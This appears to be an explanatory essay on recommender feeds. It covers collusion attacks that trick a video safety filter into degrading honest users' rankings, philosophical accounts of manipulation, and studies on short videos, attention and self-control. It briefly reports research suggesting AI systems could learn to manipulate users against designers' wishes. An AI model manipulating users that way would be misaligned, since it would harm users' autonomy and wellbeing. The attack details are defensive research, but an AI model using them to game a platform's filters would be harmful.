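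People outside a platform can steer its rankings by supplying false evidence about what users like. If a café has 20 ratings with an average of 4.0 and a rival adds ten one-star ratings, the average falls to 3.0. If the café had 2,000 ratings, the same attack would lower its average by only about 0.015. New and obscure items are therefore easier to manipulate.

Researchers call fake profiles or ratings of this kind shilling attacks. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) explains that the damage can spread beyond the rating. A recommender that favours popular items will show a falsely praised product to more people, whose genuine purchases and reviews can then make it even more popular. False ratings can also distort what the system learns about which users and items are similar.

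Attackers can recruit real people instead of creating fake accounts. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) cites research that put the price of getting 100 real users to interact with a profile at between $0.80 and $3. Others take part without pay, as when players leave negative reviews of a video game to protest against its publisher.

Small groups can strongly influence recommendations when there is little other data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) studied fans who promote a song by changing the order of their playlists. It measures their success by amplification. A value of 1 means the system recommends the song in proportion to its frequency in the training data, and a higher value means the fans have a disproportionate effect. Fans who controlled as little as 0.01 per cent of the training data could make a little-known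 artist much more visible.

### How 40 people could spoil a feed for thousands

De Toni and colleagues examined a safety filter that could be turned against the people it protects. An earlier paper, *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, had proposed the filter to keep unwanted videos below a chosen share of people's feeds. The filter estimates how likely a user is to mark each video as "not interested" and removes those above a threshold. It replaces them with videos the user has already watched without objecting.

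The filter applies the same cut-off to everyone and sets it using reports from a sample of users. If some of those users report videos dishonestly, the filter becomes stricter for everybody. De Toni and colleagues prove that the expected share of unwanted videos for honest users is then at most

max(0, α − K/(Q + 1) × r)

where α is the share that the platform allows, Q is the number of users in the sample, K is the number of them who are colluding, and r is the share of their videos that the colluders report. Suppose the platform allows 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent of the sample collude and report 30 per cent of what they see. Their reports use up 0.3 points of the allowance, leaving 0.2 per cent for everyone else.

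As a result, honest users see fewer unwanted videos, but they also lose many good ones. The researchers simulated attacks using data from Kuaishou, where people press "not interested" so rarely that a few determined users can outweigh thousands of others. A group of about 40 people, or 1 per cent of the sample, reduced the quality of honest users' rankings by up to 20 per cent. Up to 80 per cent of the videos recommended to honest users were ones they had already seen.

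The worst case requires knowledge that attackers would not normally have. The filter removes the riskiest videos first, so the most damaging reports are about videos that it considers safe, and those risk estimates are hidden inside the platform. The table shows the effect of about eight people who each report a tenth of the videos they see:

| Videos they report | Ranking quality for honest users | Share of relevant videos that reach the top 20 |
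|---|---|---|
| Those with the lowest estimated risk | −10% | −60% |
| Those with the most likes | −2% | −10% |

The simulated attackers could not target a particular topic. Reporting every video with a given tag reduced that topic's visibility no more than reporting the same number of videos at random, because the filter counts reports regardless of a video's topic. This finding applies only to the filter, because De Toni and colleagues did not retrain the recommender during the attack. A real platform might use the same reports as training data and learn to show less of the topic. It might also detect the attackers or respond differently.

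### What defences cost honest users

De Toni and colleagues propose setting a cut-off for each user based on only that user's reports. In their simulation of the strongest attack, these cut-offs almost eliminated the repeated videos and raised ranking quality by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter had to replace only about 1.5 videos in each list of 20.

This defence ignores other people's reports when setting a user's cut-off, so honest users can no longer make the filter more cautious for one another. It also has little data on new users. De Toni and colleagues suggest starting them with a preset cut-off or one borrowed from similar users, but borrowing could give organised groups back some of their influence.

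Another defence is to find the colluders and ignore them. Suppose a platform has a million users, 10,000 of whom are colluding. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the colluders and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 9,000 colluders and 19,800 honest users, so more than two-thirds of the users it ignores will be honest. Honest users who report many videos are especially likely to be flagged. Requiring stronger evidence would protect more honest users but miss more colluders.

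Platforms also keep details of their rankings secret, partly to make manipulation harder. This secrecy makes it harder for honest users and researchers to check whether a platform favours its own products. Hiding likes and ratings would make fake ones less persuasive, but it would also remove information that can help people find good items.

Some coordination improves recommendations. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a group of users who deliberately interact with neglected content so that the system learns to recommend it to people who want it. In a simulation, this significantly improved recommendations for users with niche tastes and barely affected the system's overall accuracy. A platform that discarded all coordinated activity would lose this benefit. However, it may not be able to tell from its logs alone whether a sudden increase in likes comes from people trying to help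 a neglected artist or from people the artist has paid.

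## When a recommendation counts as manipulation

Suppose a user of a short-video app scrolls past dieting videos in the afternoon but often watches them to the end after midnight. The app's ranking model learns this pattern and scores the videos higher at that hour, so her feed fills up with them. Nobody at the company chose the topic or the time. She is unhappy about her weight, and most mornings she wishes she had gone to sleep instead.

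Many people would call this manipulation, and it seems to fit the working definition of influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. But philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, whether anyone has to intend it, and whose intention counts, so they would judge this feed differently.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it even if they tried. This distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which usually happen in the open. Rational persuasion offers the person reasons to weigh, while coercion leaves them only one sensible option. Deception is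 one kind of manipulation, but a manipulator can also play on desires and emotions without saying anything false.

The dieting feed does exploit a weakness. Susser and colleagues count personal fears and circumstances as weaknesses, along with the biases that most people share. In their closest example, a psychiatrist advertises to people suspected of having depression, only at the times of day when they probably feel worst. They would condemn this as manipulative, though they see little wrong with showing visitors to a health website a doctor's contact details.

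It is less clear whether the influence is hidden. Most users know that a feed responds to what they watch, but this user may not realise that hers also responds to the time of day. Susser and colleagues add that people stop noticing an interface once they are used to it, which makes its influence easier to miss.

Intention is the harder condition to meet. The psychiatrist picks the hour because patients feel low then, but the app's engineers made no such choice, and the model has no concept of a weakness. Michel and Gandon (2024) point out in *Pay Attention* that a recommendation algorithm finds features that let it exploit what a psychologist would call a trait or bias, without discovering the trait or bias itself. Here those features are "dieting" and "after midnight". On a strict reading of the definition, then, the feed does not manipulate her until somebody at the company notices the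 pattern and decides to keep it.

### Influence that ignores a person's reasons

Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden. In one of the paper's examples, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why and tries to ignore them, but she begins to wonder whether she should have children. Klenk thinks the advertisers are manipulating her even though she understands what they are doing.

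Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be successfully hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices it. Whether the app manipulates the dieting user would then depend on how observant she is, and she might seem partly to blame for not noticing. Governments might also prefer educating users over restraining companies. A defender could say that an attempt to hide the influence is enough, but Susser and colleagues require the attempt to succeed.

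On Klenk's own account, someone acts manipulatively when two things are true:

- They aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method.
- They disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The company wants the user to keep watching, so it selects videos by their predicted engagement, and would do so whether or not they showed her any reason to stay up. That makes the feed manipulative on Klenk's account, even if nobody meant any harm and she knows how it works. Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because people took "carelessness" to mean that manipulators are lazy. A company can measure viewing time carefully and still be indifferent to its viewers' reasons.

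The drawback of this account is its breadth. If the app selects a bicycle-repair video in the same way, that is manipulative too, even when a cyclist has an excellent reason to watch it. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling counts as manipulation, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. This reply is consistent, but something else then has to explain why the dieting videos are worse than the bicycle video.

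### Whose intention counts

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that an AI system's intention to manipulate could come from its designer. The designers of the dieting feed intended to keep people watching, but not to exploit anyone's worries about their weight. The paper also suggests that foreseeable harm could replace intention as the test, as in the law of negligence. Whether the feed was manipulative would then depend on what a careful company would have expected from a model that uses the time of day, though courts and regulators have their own tests.

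The blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses instead on whether influence is non-accidental, so that it does not exclude recommender systems from the start. The dieting feed's influence is non-accidental because the system selects the videos for their tendency to keep her watching.

In 2023 Micah Carroll, who had led the simulation of changing tastes, worked with a different group on manipulation that a system's designers did not intend. They consider whether a system has an incentive to change people's behaviour, whether it acts with intent, and whether its influence is covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) draws on this approach. A system has intent in this sense if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, even if it is not conscious. This separates systems that influence people incidentally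 from those that do so as a means to an end. Carroll and colleagues conclude that, without an agreed definition and reliable ways to measure manipulation, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people against their designers' wishes, and they recommend precautions.

Under their approach, whether a recommendation counts as manipulation depends on how the company trained the feed. A short-horizon ranker shows a dieting video because the user will probably watch it. A long-horizon ranker might show the same video because it makes her anxious and anxious users come back. Its choice would then depend on how the video changes her, which is much closer to planning. She could not tell the two rankers apart from one night's feed.

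The table applies each account to three versions of the case:

| Account | Nobody at the company has noticed | The company notices and keeps the pattern | The app tells her and continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, because nobody intends it | Yes, if she could not easily find out | No, because she knows |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Designer's intention to exploit a weakness | No | Probably | Probably |
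| Foreseeable harm | Depends on what a careful company would expect | Yes, if harm is likely | Yes, if harm is still likely |
| Carroll and colleagues' approach | Only if the system plans around its effect on her and she is unaware of it | The same | Probably not, because the influence is no longer covert |

### Wishes about wishes

The feed may interfere with the user's autonomy even if nobody has manipulated her. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to watch another video, from second-order desires about which desires to have and act on. His best-known example is an addict who tries to resist the addiction and fails. Similarly, at midnight the user wants to keep watching but wishes that this desire didn't control what she does.

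In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) uses this distinction to criticise current feeds. Brown argues that living authentically involves acting on desires that one endorses on reflection. Engagement does not reveal whether a person endorses what she is doing. Someone who stops on a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, or she may think such videos are a waste of time. She may have watched it because she hated it, or not watched it at all because her husband was talking to her. Brown concludes that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design.

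That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. If viewing time were unrelated to what people endorse, a feed based on it would sometimes satisfy their second-order desires and sometimes frustrate them. To show that feeds systematically frustrate these desires, Brown would need evidence that people tend to watch more of what they later regret, which the model of impulsive and reflective decisions allows for. This tendency is plausible for dieting videos at midnight, but much less so for videos about bicycle repair.

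Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation always reduces autonomy. Susser and colleagues believe it does, because it can lead people to pursue ends they did not choose or to act for reasons that are not their own. They think manipulation harms autonomy even when it makes someone healthier, though a large enough benefit could occasionally justify it. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. In their view, anyone who claims that manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to test this empirically.

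Endorsing a desire may not be enough to make a person autonomous, since a feed could also change what she endorses. After six months of dieting videos, a user might wholeheartedly approve of her desire to lose weight. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) compares theories that define autonomy by endorsement with theories that require people to respond to good reasons. If a doctor told the user that she was underweight and she kept dieting, she would be acting on a desire she endorsed while ignoring a strong reason to stop.

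### Can a feed respect wishes it does not know?

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a platform cannot solve the problem without learning what people think of their own preferences. A meta-preference is a preference about a preference. Ashton and Franklin distinguish four combinations, which here would be:

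| | She likes dieting videos | She dislikes dieting videos |
|---|---|---|
| She is happy about that | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| She wishes she felt differently | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Two women with identical viewing records might both grow more interested in dieting, and by the same amount. One is a boxer who has to make her weight class and is glad that the videos motivate her. The other is recovering from an eating disorder and wishes she did not want to watch them. A penalty for moving tastes away from their natural course, like the one in Carroll's earlier simulation, would treat both changes alike. Ashton and Franklin argue that only the women's meta-preferences can show which change is welcome.

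They are right that viewing records cannot settle this, but a platform could stop using the time of day, or remove the incentive to change users' tastes, without knowing what users wish. The boxer might lose something she values, which is Ashton and Franklin's reason for not preventing preference changes altogether, but these remedies could still prevent some manipulation.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people how an item might change their preferences and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred and let them correct it. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might get past these safeguards by first changing people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what to prefer. Useful warnings would also be hard to produce, because they would have to predict how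 a video will change someone's tastes, and researchers have struggled to measure such changes even afterwards.

### The case for recommendations

People have long relied on friends and critics to tell them what to watch. Bonicalzi and colleagues take seriously the possibility that automated recommendations are no more harmful than word of mouth. Psychologists have found that even trivial features of a situation can affect what people do, although some of these findings are disputed. Nobody chooses free of outside influence, so if autonomy required that freedom, nobody would be autonomous.

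Recommendations can also help people act on their own aims. By reducing the time someone spends searching, a recommender can give her more time to think about the options that remain. It can suggest something she would never have looked for but is glad to find. If it favours trustworthy sources, it can help her rely on experts on questions she has no time to investigate herself. In all these cases, the recommender has influenced her choice and arguably increased her autonomy.

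Brown criticises feeds but thinks they can also help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix increasingly recommended series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". The recommendations raised a question that she answered for herself. The dieting user might likewise look at her midnight feed and realise how much she worries about her weight.

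A user could also draw the wrong conclusion from a recommendation. In one of Brown's hypothetical cases, a progressive Muslim woman is shown content aimed at conservative Muslims because of the neighbourhood she lives in, but she concludes that she must behave like a conservative Muslim. Brown therefore thinks it is of little use to tell people that "users like you" enjoyed a video without telling them how those users are like them.

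Another argument comes from Thaler and Sunstein's defence of nudging. As Susser and colleagues summarise it, even slight changes in how options appear affect people's decisions, so anyone who arranges the options will influence what people choose, and might as well do so for their benefit, for instance by setting defaults that encourage saving for retirement. A feed has to show some video next, so it cannot avoid influencing its users. An app that showed fewer dieting videos in response to late-night viewing would also be nudging, probably for the better.

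Finally, people can ignore recommendations. A user can swipe past a dieting video in a second or close the app, and nobody punishes her for it.

These arguments are convincing against the view that recommendation is always manipulative, but they are a weaker defense of the dieting feed. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges that make people better off. Some video has to come next, but that does not justify choosing it by viewing time. Susser and colleagues think that even a well-meant nudge can be manipulative. For example, putting healthy food at eye level works without people noticing, whereas a nutrition label encourages them to think.

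The comparison with word of mouth has limits too. A friend who recommends a diet to someone may notice that the advice upsets her, and is unlikely to repeat it late every night. People also find it harder to ignore a recommendation when they do not notice its influence, and few participants in the Reddit experiment realised that a post's position had affected them. When videos start automatically, the user is watching before she has decided whether she wants to, and the app may record her hesitation as interest.

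### Does disclosure remove the wrong?

Suppose the app adds a message to each of these videos saying she is seeing it because she often watches dieting videos after midnight. The influence is no longer hidden, so it no longer meets Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation. But they doubt that a notice is enough to neutralise manipulation in practice, because she would also need to know who was influencing her, how and why. A notice short enough to take in would leave out important information. The app's message, for example, explains why the system picked the video, but not that the company profits from keeping her awake.

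On Klenk's account, the message makes no difference unless the company also starts to care whether its method shows Zaire a reason to watch. She already knew everything such a message could have told her. Ashton and Franklin agree that people can be manipulated even when they know exactly how the manipulation works.

Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish acting autonomously from having a right to be treated as someone who can make her own decisions. If a company's message helps a user put her phone down, she has acted autonomously. The company may still have violated her right by trying to exploit her, just as sending a phishing email is wrong even if the recipient recognises the scam.

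The chatbot experiments suggest that a disclosure works better when it states the aim to persuade than when it only says "Sponsored", but they did not test habits that people already regretted. The dieting user may know that she should stop watching but find it hard to do so at midnight. A setting that blocks dieting videos after 11 p.m. would probably help her more than a message, because she could turn it on in the afternoon.

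### What researchers would need to measure

Each account requires different evidence, and much of it is not in the viewing logs:

| Account | What to find out | A possible test for the dieting feed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Whether users know about the influence or could easily discover it, whether it exploits a weakness, and whether anyone intended it | Ask users why they see the videos, compare the effect when they are tired and rested, and check what staff knew |
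| Indifference to reasons | Why the company chose this way of ranking | Check whether it would have kept the ranking if the videos gave viewers no reason to watch |
| Foreseeable harm | What the company knew or should have known | Examine complaints and internal research from before the pattern appeared |
| Carroll and colleagues' approach | Whether the system's choices depend on changing the user, and whether she is aware of this | Retrain it so that it cannot gain from changing her, and see whether it still shows the videos |
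| Second-order desires | Whether users endorse the desires that the feed satisfies | Ask them the next day which videos they are glad they watched |

Researchers sometimes use simpler measures instead. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that warns people about a chatbot's manipulation, measures changes in their beliefs to test whether the warning works. Belief change is relatively easy to measure, but good arguments also change beliefs, so belief change alone cannot distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* describes covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but notes that it fails in some cases, such as guilt trips, which can work without being hidden.

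Klenk's account makes manipulation depend on the company's reasons, which outsiders rarely see. Internal rules for approving new rankings could be good evidence of those reasons. If a company approves every change that increases viewing time and never asks whether viewers found the videos worthwhile, it is probably indifferent to the viewers' reasons.

Second-order desires are easier to ask about, but the answers may depend on the time of day. At one in the morning, the user might say the videos help her, and the next afternoon she might say she wants them gone. Researchers would need a reason to trust one answer over the other. They could ask her on several days, when she is rested and has not just been watching, and see whether her answer stays the same.

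## Whether short-video feeds weaken concentration

Another common worry is that watching hours of short videos leaves people less able to concentrate afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from surveys. In *Feeds, feelings, and focus*, Nguyen, Walters and colleagues (2025) combined 71 studies with 98,299 participants. People who engaged more with short videos did worse on measures of cognition overall, with a correlation of −0.34. The correlation was −0.38 for attention and −0.41 for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse.

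The total of 71 studies overstates the evidence on concentration. Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2025) points out in *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain* that the results for cognition rest on only 14 studies, all from China. Most of the 71 looked at mental health.

### What a correlation of −0.38 means

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means two measures have no straight-line relationship. With a correlation of −0.38, someone whose use is one standard deviation above average would typically score 0.38 standard deviations below average on attention, at about the 35th percentile. If both measures follow bell curves, about 62 of every 100 people in the heavier-using half would fall in the lower half for attention, compared with 38 of every 100 in the lighter-using half. Differences in use would account for about 14 per cent (0.38 squared) of the variation in attention.

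The size of the correlation depends a great deal on how researchers measured use. Nolan Brown gives the figures for cognition overall, and the last column converts them in the same way:

| What researchers measured | Correlation with cognition | Heavier users in the lower half for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent watching | −0.20 | 56 in 100 |
| Addiction (habitual, uncontrollable use) | −0.37 | 62 in 100 |
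| Emotional attachment to the apps | −0.55 | 69 in 100 |

Nolan Brown argues that if watching short videos damaged people's minds, viewing time should matter more than it does. Addiction questionnaires include questions about uncontrollable use, so they partly measure self-control. It is therefore unsurprising that people with high scores also do badly on tests of inhibitory control.

This is a good reason to discount the larger correlations, but the weak correlation with viewing time may understate the real one. *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental health* (Dolan, 2025) notes that many of the studies relied on people's own reports of their use, which can be inaccurate. Random errors in those reports pull a correlation towards zero. If people's estimates had a correlation of 0.6 with their real viewing time, a true correlation of −0.33 would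 show up as −0.20.

Total time may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Association of Short-Form Video Use With Attention Control and Sleep Quality* (2026), a survey of medical students, found that attention control had no significant link to viewing time but a moderate one to how often students watched. Ten three-minute visits to an app interrupt an afternoon more than one half-hour visit does. But the link could also run the other way, since people who are easily distracted probably pick up their phones more often.

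Like other survey results, these correlations can't show that short videos caused the difference, and many of the studies did little to rule out other explanations. According to Nguyen and colleagues, only 48 per cent of the studies adjusted for any other factor, most often age and gender, and about 10 per cent took account of general social media use. Most of the studies therefore couldn't separate any effect of heavy TikTok use from that of checking Instagram all day.

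### After half an hour of short videos

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Swiping Disrupts Switching*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 72 students into three equal groups. For 30 minutes, one group swiped through short clips on a phone, another watched a nature documentary, and the third sat quietly holding an object about the size and weight of a phone.

Straight afterwards, everyone did a task in which the rule kept changing. After a triangle, they had to say whether the next digit was odd or even, and after an upside-down triangle, whether it was above or below five. In one block, the digit appeared as soon as the triangle disappeared. In the other, it appeared half a second later, which gave people time to prepare for a change of rule.

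Luo and colleagues divided each person's response time by the share of answers they got right, so a lower score is better. Someone who takes one second and gets 90 per cent right scores 1.11. When the rule had just changed, the extra half-second improved scores by 0.17 in the documentary group and 0.21 in the group that sat quietly, but made practically no difference in the short-video group. Luo and colleagues conclude that short videos temporarily made people worse at preparing for what came next.

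This is weak evidence. The short-video group got 88 per cent of answers right and the others 91 per cent, but overall speed and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Nobody took the test before watching, so the groups may have differed from the start. The analysis also seems to contain a mistake. With 72 people in three separate groups, the statistical test of the main result should have 69 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations left for estimating chance variation. The paper reports 46, which would be correct if the same 24 people had taken part in all three conditions. If the analysis treated the data that way, its significance tests are unreliable.

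A second line of experiments tests prospective memory, or remembering to carry out an intention, such as taking a pill after dinner. *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory* (Zhai, Guo and Wang, 2026) analysed results from 106 students. About half spent 40 minutes watching whatever their usual short-video app recommended. The others spent the same time on long videos they chose themselves and had to watch each one for at least ten minutes.

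All the students then judged whether the colour of a word matched one of four coloured blocks they had just seen. They did this 76 times. Four more times, they had to remember to press the space bar instead, some when either of two particular words appeared and others when a word was red.

Students who had watched short videos remembered the instruction 47 per cent of the time (about 1.9 times out of four), compared with 62 per cent (about 2.5 times) for the others. The difference is roughly half a standard deviation. The two groups did about equally well on the colour task. Zhai and colleagues excluded nine people from the short-video group and five from the other because they forgot the instruction completely or did no better than chance on the colour task. These exclusions may have hidden part of the difference between the groups.

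### Why might people forget?

Zhai and colleagues tested the theory of attention residue, in which part of a person's attention stays with the last activity after she has moved on to the next. Someone already judging colours will easily notice a red word, but watching for two particular words takes more attention. The theory therefore predicts that short videos should make people worse at noticing the two words but not at noticing red. But the short-video group did worse at both, by 14 percentage points with the two words and 15 points with red.

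In a second experiment, 64 students had only one word to watch for. The short-video group remembered 51 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Zhai and colleagues take this as a sign that a single cue protects people. But the margin of error is about 17 points either way, so the result is consistent with either no effect or one as large as in the first experiment.

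Two earlier experiments that Zhai and colleagues describe suggest that frequent switching causes the harm. In 2023 Chiossi and colleagues gave people a break during which they rested or used Twitter, YouTube or TikTok. Prospective memory got worse only in the TikTok group. In 2025 Barton and Smyth let some people switch between short videos as often as they liked and limited how often others could switch. Only the people who could switch freely got worse.

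Luo's and Zhai's teams tested people right after the videos and not again the next day, so their experiments can't show whether years of watching short videos would make people more forgetful on days when they watch none. Even a temporary effect could matter in daily life. For example, a student who watches short videos in the break between two lectures might forget to hand in her assignment at the second.

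### Evidence over weeks

In *Algorithmic short-video music consumption and academic related functions*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed Chinese university students three times, about six weeks apart. Of the 920 who began, 820 completed all three surveys. Students reported how often they came across short videos with music, kept watching because of the music, and went on to more recommended clips. They also rated their own ability to focus, ignore distractions and return to a task, which gave an attention score between 20 and 80.

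A simplified version of the model that Dong and colleagues used is:

A₂ = a × A₁ + b × V₁ + other measures

Here A is the attention score, V is short-video music use on a five-point scale, and the numbers 1 and 2 stand for consecutive surveys. A negative b means that heavier viewers tended to score lower at the next survey than lighter viewers who started with the same attention score. The estimate of b was negative for both pairs of surveys. Each extra point of use predicted an attention score 2.1 points lower at the second survey and 1.4 points lower at the third. These differences are fairly small, since the standard deviation of the scores was about 7.5 points.

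Dong and colleagues also found significant paths in the opposite direction, and they suggest that students with weaker attention or self-regulation may be drawn to short videos. The correlations they publish support this. Using only the attention and video scores, and holding earlier use constant, weaker attention predicts heavier use at the next survey:

| Interval | More video use predicting weaker attention | Weaker attention predicting more video use |
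|---|---|---|
| First to second survey | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Second to third survey | −0.15 | −0.13 |

The figures are in standard deviations. Those in the middle column are slightly larger than Dong and colleagues' own estimates of −0.17 and −0.12, which also account for procrastination and absorption in academic work. Effects in the two directions could reinforce each other, with inattentive students watching more and then finding it even harder to concentrate.

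The order of the surveys does not rule out other causes. Suppose a student's noisy flatmates make it hard for her to concentrate all year and also drive her to her phone. If she happens to rate her attention higher than usual in the first survey and at her usual level in the second, her heavy viewing will seem to have predicted the drop. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their model mixes lasting differences between students with changes within each student. They also relied entirely on students' self-reports.

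### Two weeks without mobile internet

*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing for a lasting effect. The researchers recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Calls and text messages still worked, and people could go online on a computer or tablet. A randomly chosen half started immediately, while the rest waited two weeks and served as the comparison group.

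Castelo and colleagues measured sustained attention with a five-minute test in which pictures of cities and mountains fade into one another. People press a key for each city and hold back for each mountain. Nine out of ten pictures are cities. The score takes into account both missed cities and wrong presses. In the group that blocked mobile internet first, the score rose from 2.75 to 2.91. The waiting group's score went from 2.85 to 2.81, then rose to 3.00 after its own two weeks without mobile internet.

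Castelo and colleagues report that the first group gained 0.24 standard deviations, but they divide by the spread of people's changes in score. Divided by the spread of scores between people, the gain is about 0.2 standard deviations. They say the gain is about the same size as ten years of age-related decline on this test. Only 59 per cent of the first group improved, compared with 46 per cent of those still waiting.

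Self-reported lapses in attention fell by 0.79 standard deviations in the first group, a much larger change than the 0.24 on the test. People may notice improvements in daily life that a five-minute test misses, but they also knew the study was about phones and well-being, and may have reported what they expected to feel. That possibility is a reason to be cautious about surveys that rely on self-rated attention, such as Dong and colleagues'.

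Most participants found the block hard to stick to. Only 266 of the 467 set it up, and 119 kept it on for at least ten of the 14 days. The main analysis includes people who didn't comply, so it probably underestimates the effect of keeping the block on. But it excludes people who dropped out, who started with worse attention and mental health than those who stayed. More than 80 per cent of participants wanted to use their phones less, so the result may not apply to people who are content with their habits.

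The benefit may have outlasted the block. Two weeks after getting mobile internet back, the first group scored 2.85, between its starting score and its best. But its members were still using their phones less than at the start (265 minutes a day, compared with 314), so this doesn't show that the gain would last if they fully returned to their old habits.

Castelo and colleagues found that during the block people slept a little more, felt more in control of themselves, and spent more time with friends, outdoors and exercising. These changes helped to account for the improvement in mood but not in attention. The researchers suggest that having fewer distractions may let people practise concentrating on one thing.

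According to Nguyen and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in a survey that heavier users of short videos had poorer sustained attention. But when the same team ran a longer experiment, short videos produced no significant change.

### Are the recommendations to blame?

If short-video apps weaken concentration, the cause could be personalised recommendations, the length of the videos, the swiping, or the presence of a phone that is always online. These causes call for different remedies. For example, switching off personalisation would do little about a problem caused by 20-second clips.

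Luo and colleagues tested clips without personalisation by showing everyone the same set of videos, which the app had recommended to 65 other students. Any effect must therefore come from the clips themselves, from swiping, or from the clips being more exciting than a nature documentary. Zhai and colleagues did use personalised feeds, but their comparison group watched longer videos as well as choosing its own, so the experiment can't separate the effect of personalisation from that of video length. Barton and Smyth's result depended on how freely people could change videos, which suggests that switching contributes to the effect.

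Participants in the study by Castelo and colleagues lost email, news, maps and games on their phones, as well as TikTok and Instagram. The result is therefore evidence about the effect of being constantly online, and social feeds may account for most of the effect or very little of it.

An experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, could provide better evidence. In *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, Qianyun Gao, Yu Gao and colleagues describe a plan to randomly assign users to three groups for four weeks, beginning in December 2024. One group uses Douyin as usual. Another logs out and watches only as guests, so the app can't personalise their feeds from their accounts. The third does not use Douyin.

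Suppose the groups' average scores on an attention test came out in one of two ways:

| | Normal use | No personalisation | No use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result 1 | 50 | 52 | 53 |
| Result 2 | 50 | 50 | 53 |

In the first case, removing personalisation gains people two of the three points they would gain by giving up Douyin. In the second it gains them nothing, so the harm would have to come from something the guest version shares with the normal one, such as short clips. Even in the first case, the two points could come from spending less time on the app rather than from seeing different videos, because people may watch less when the feed is less appealing. The researchers plan to collect screen-time records, which should help tell these explanations apart.

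The choice of tests could hide an effect, because the plan combines two different tests with people's ratings of their own efficiency in a single index. In the Stroop test, people name the colour of a printed word while ignoring what it says, for example when "green" appears in red, which requires concentration and inhibitory control. Raven's matrices ask people to complete a visual pattern and mainly test reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues found no link between reasoning and short videos. If only concentration suffers, the Stroop results alone would show it more clearly than the combined index.

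The public registry entry, *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (2025), lists 750 planned participants and no results. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (2022) describes a smaller 2022 trial with the same three groups. Its registry entry lists no results either, but a seminar abstract from November 2022, *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, appears to be about this trial. It reports that cognitive ability did not change in the group without personalisation or the group that gave up Douyin, though people without personalisation said they worked or studied more efficiently.

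The abstract gives no figures, and the 2022 trial planned for only 75 people in each group. With groups that small, the margin of error for a simple comparison of two groups is about 0.3 standard deviations. An improvement as large as the one Castelo and colleagues found could easily go undetected, especially since attention was only one part of the 2022 trial's measure of intelligence. The later trial, with 250 people in each group, would have a margin of about 0.18.

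## Whether personalised feeds reduce control over time spent

People can concentrate well and still spend longer on an app than they meant to. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of how often people give in to temptations they are trying to resist. Participants gave in about 30 per cent of the time with smoking and with alcohol, but 76 per cent of the time with media. The media figure covers television as well as social media, so personalised feeds cannot be the only reason people watch more than they intend.

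### What could keep a session going

When a television programme ends, the viewer has to decide whether to start another. Researchers call such moments stopping cues, and autoplay weakens them. Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer steps in, according to *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024). Endless scrolling has a similar effect because the page never ends. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, both features would raise moreishness, the chance that someone continues on impulse.

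Short videos may add to the problem. Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study by Renjie Bao of Princeton University, who examined a US platform that sells dramas in one-minute episodes. Bao estimates that a temptation to watch lasts 11.2 minutes on average. Someone deciding whether to start a two-hour film will therefore no longer be tempted for most of the film. A one-minute episode ends while she is still tempted, and she then has to resist the next one.

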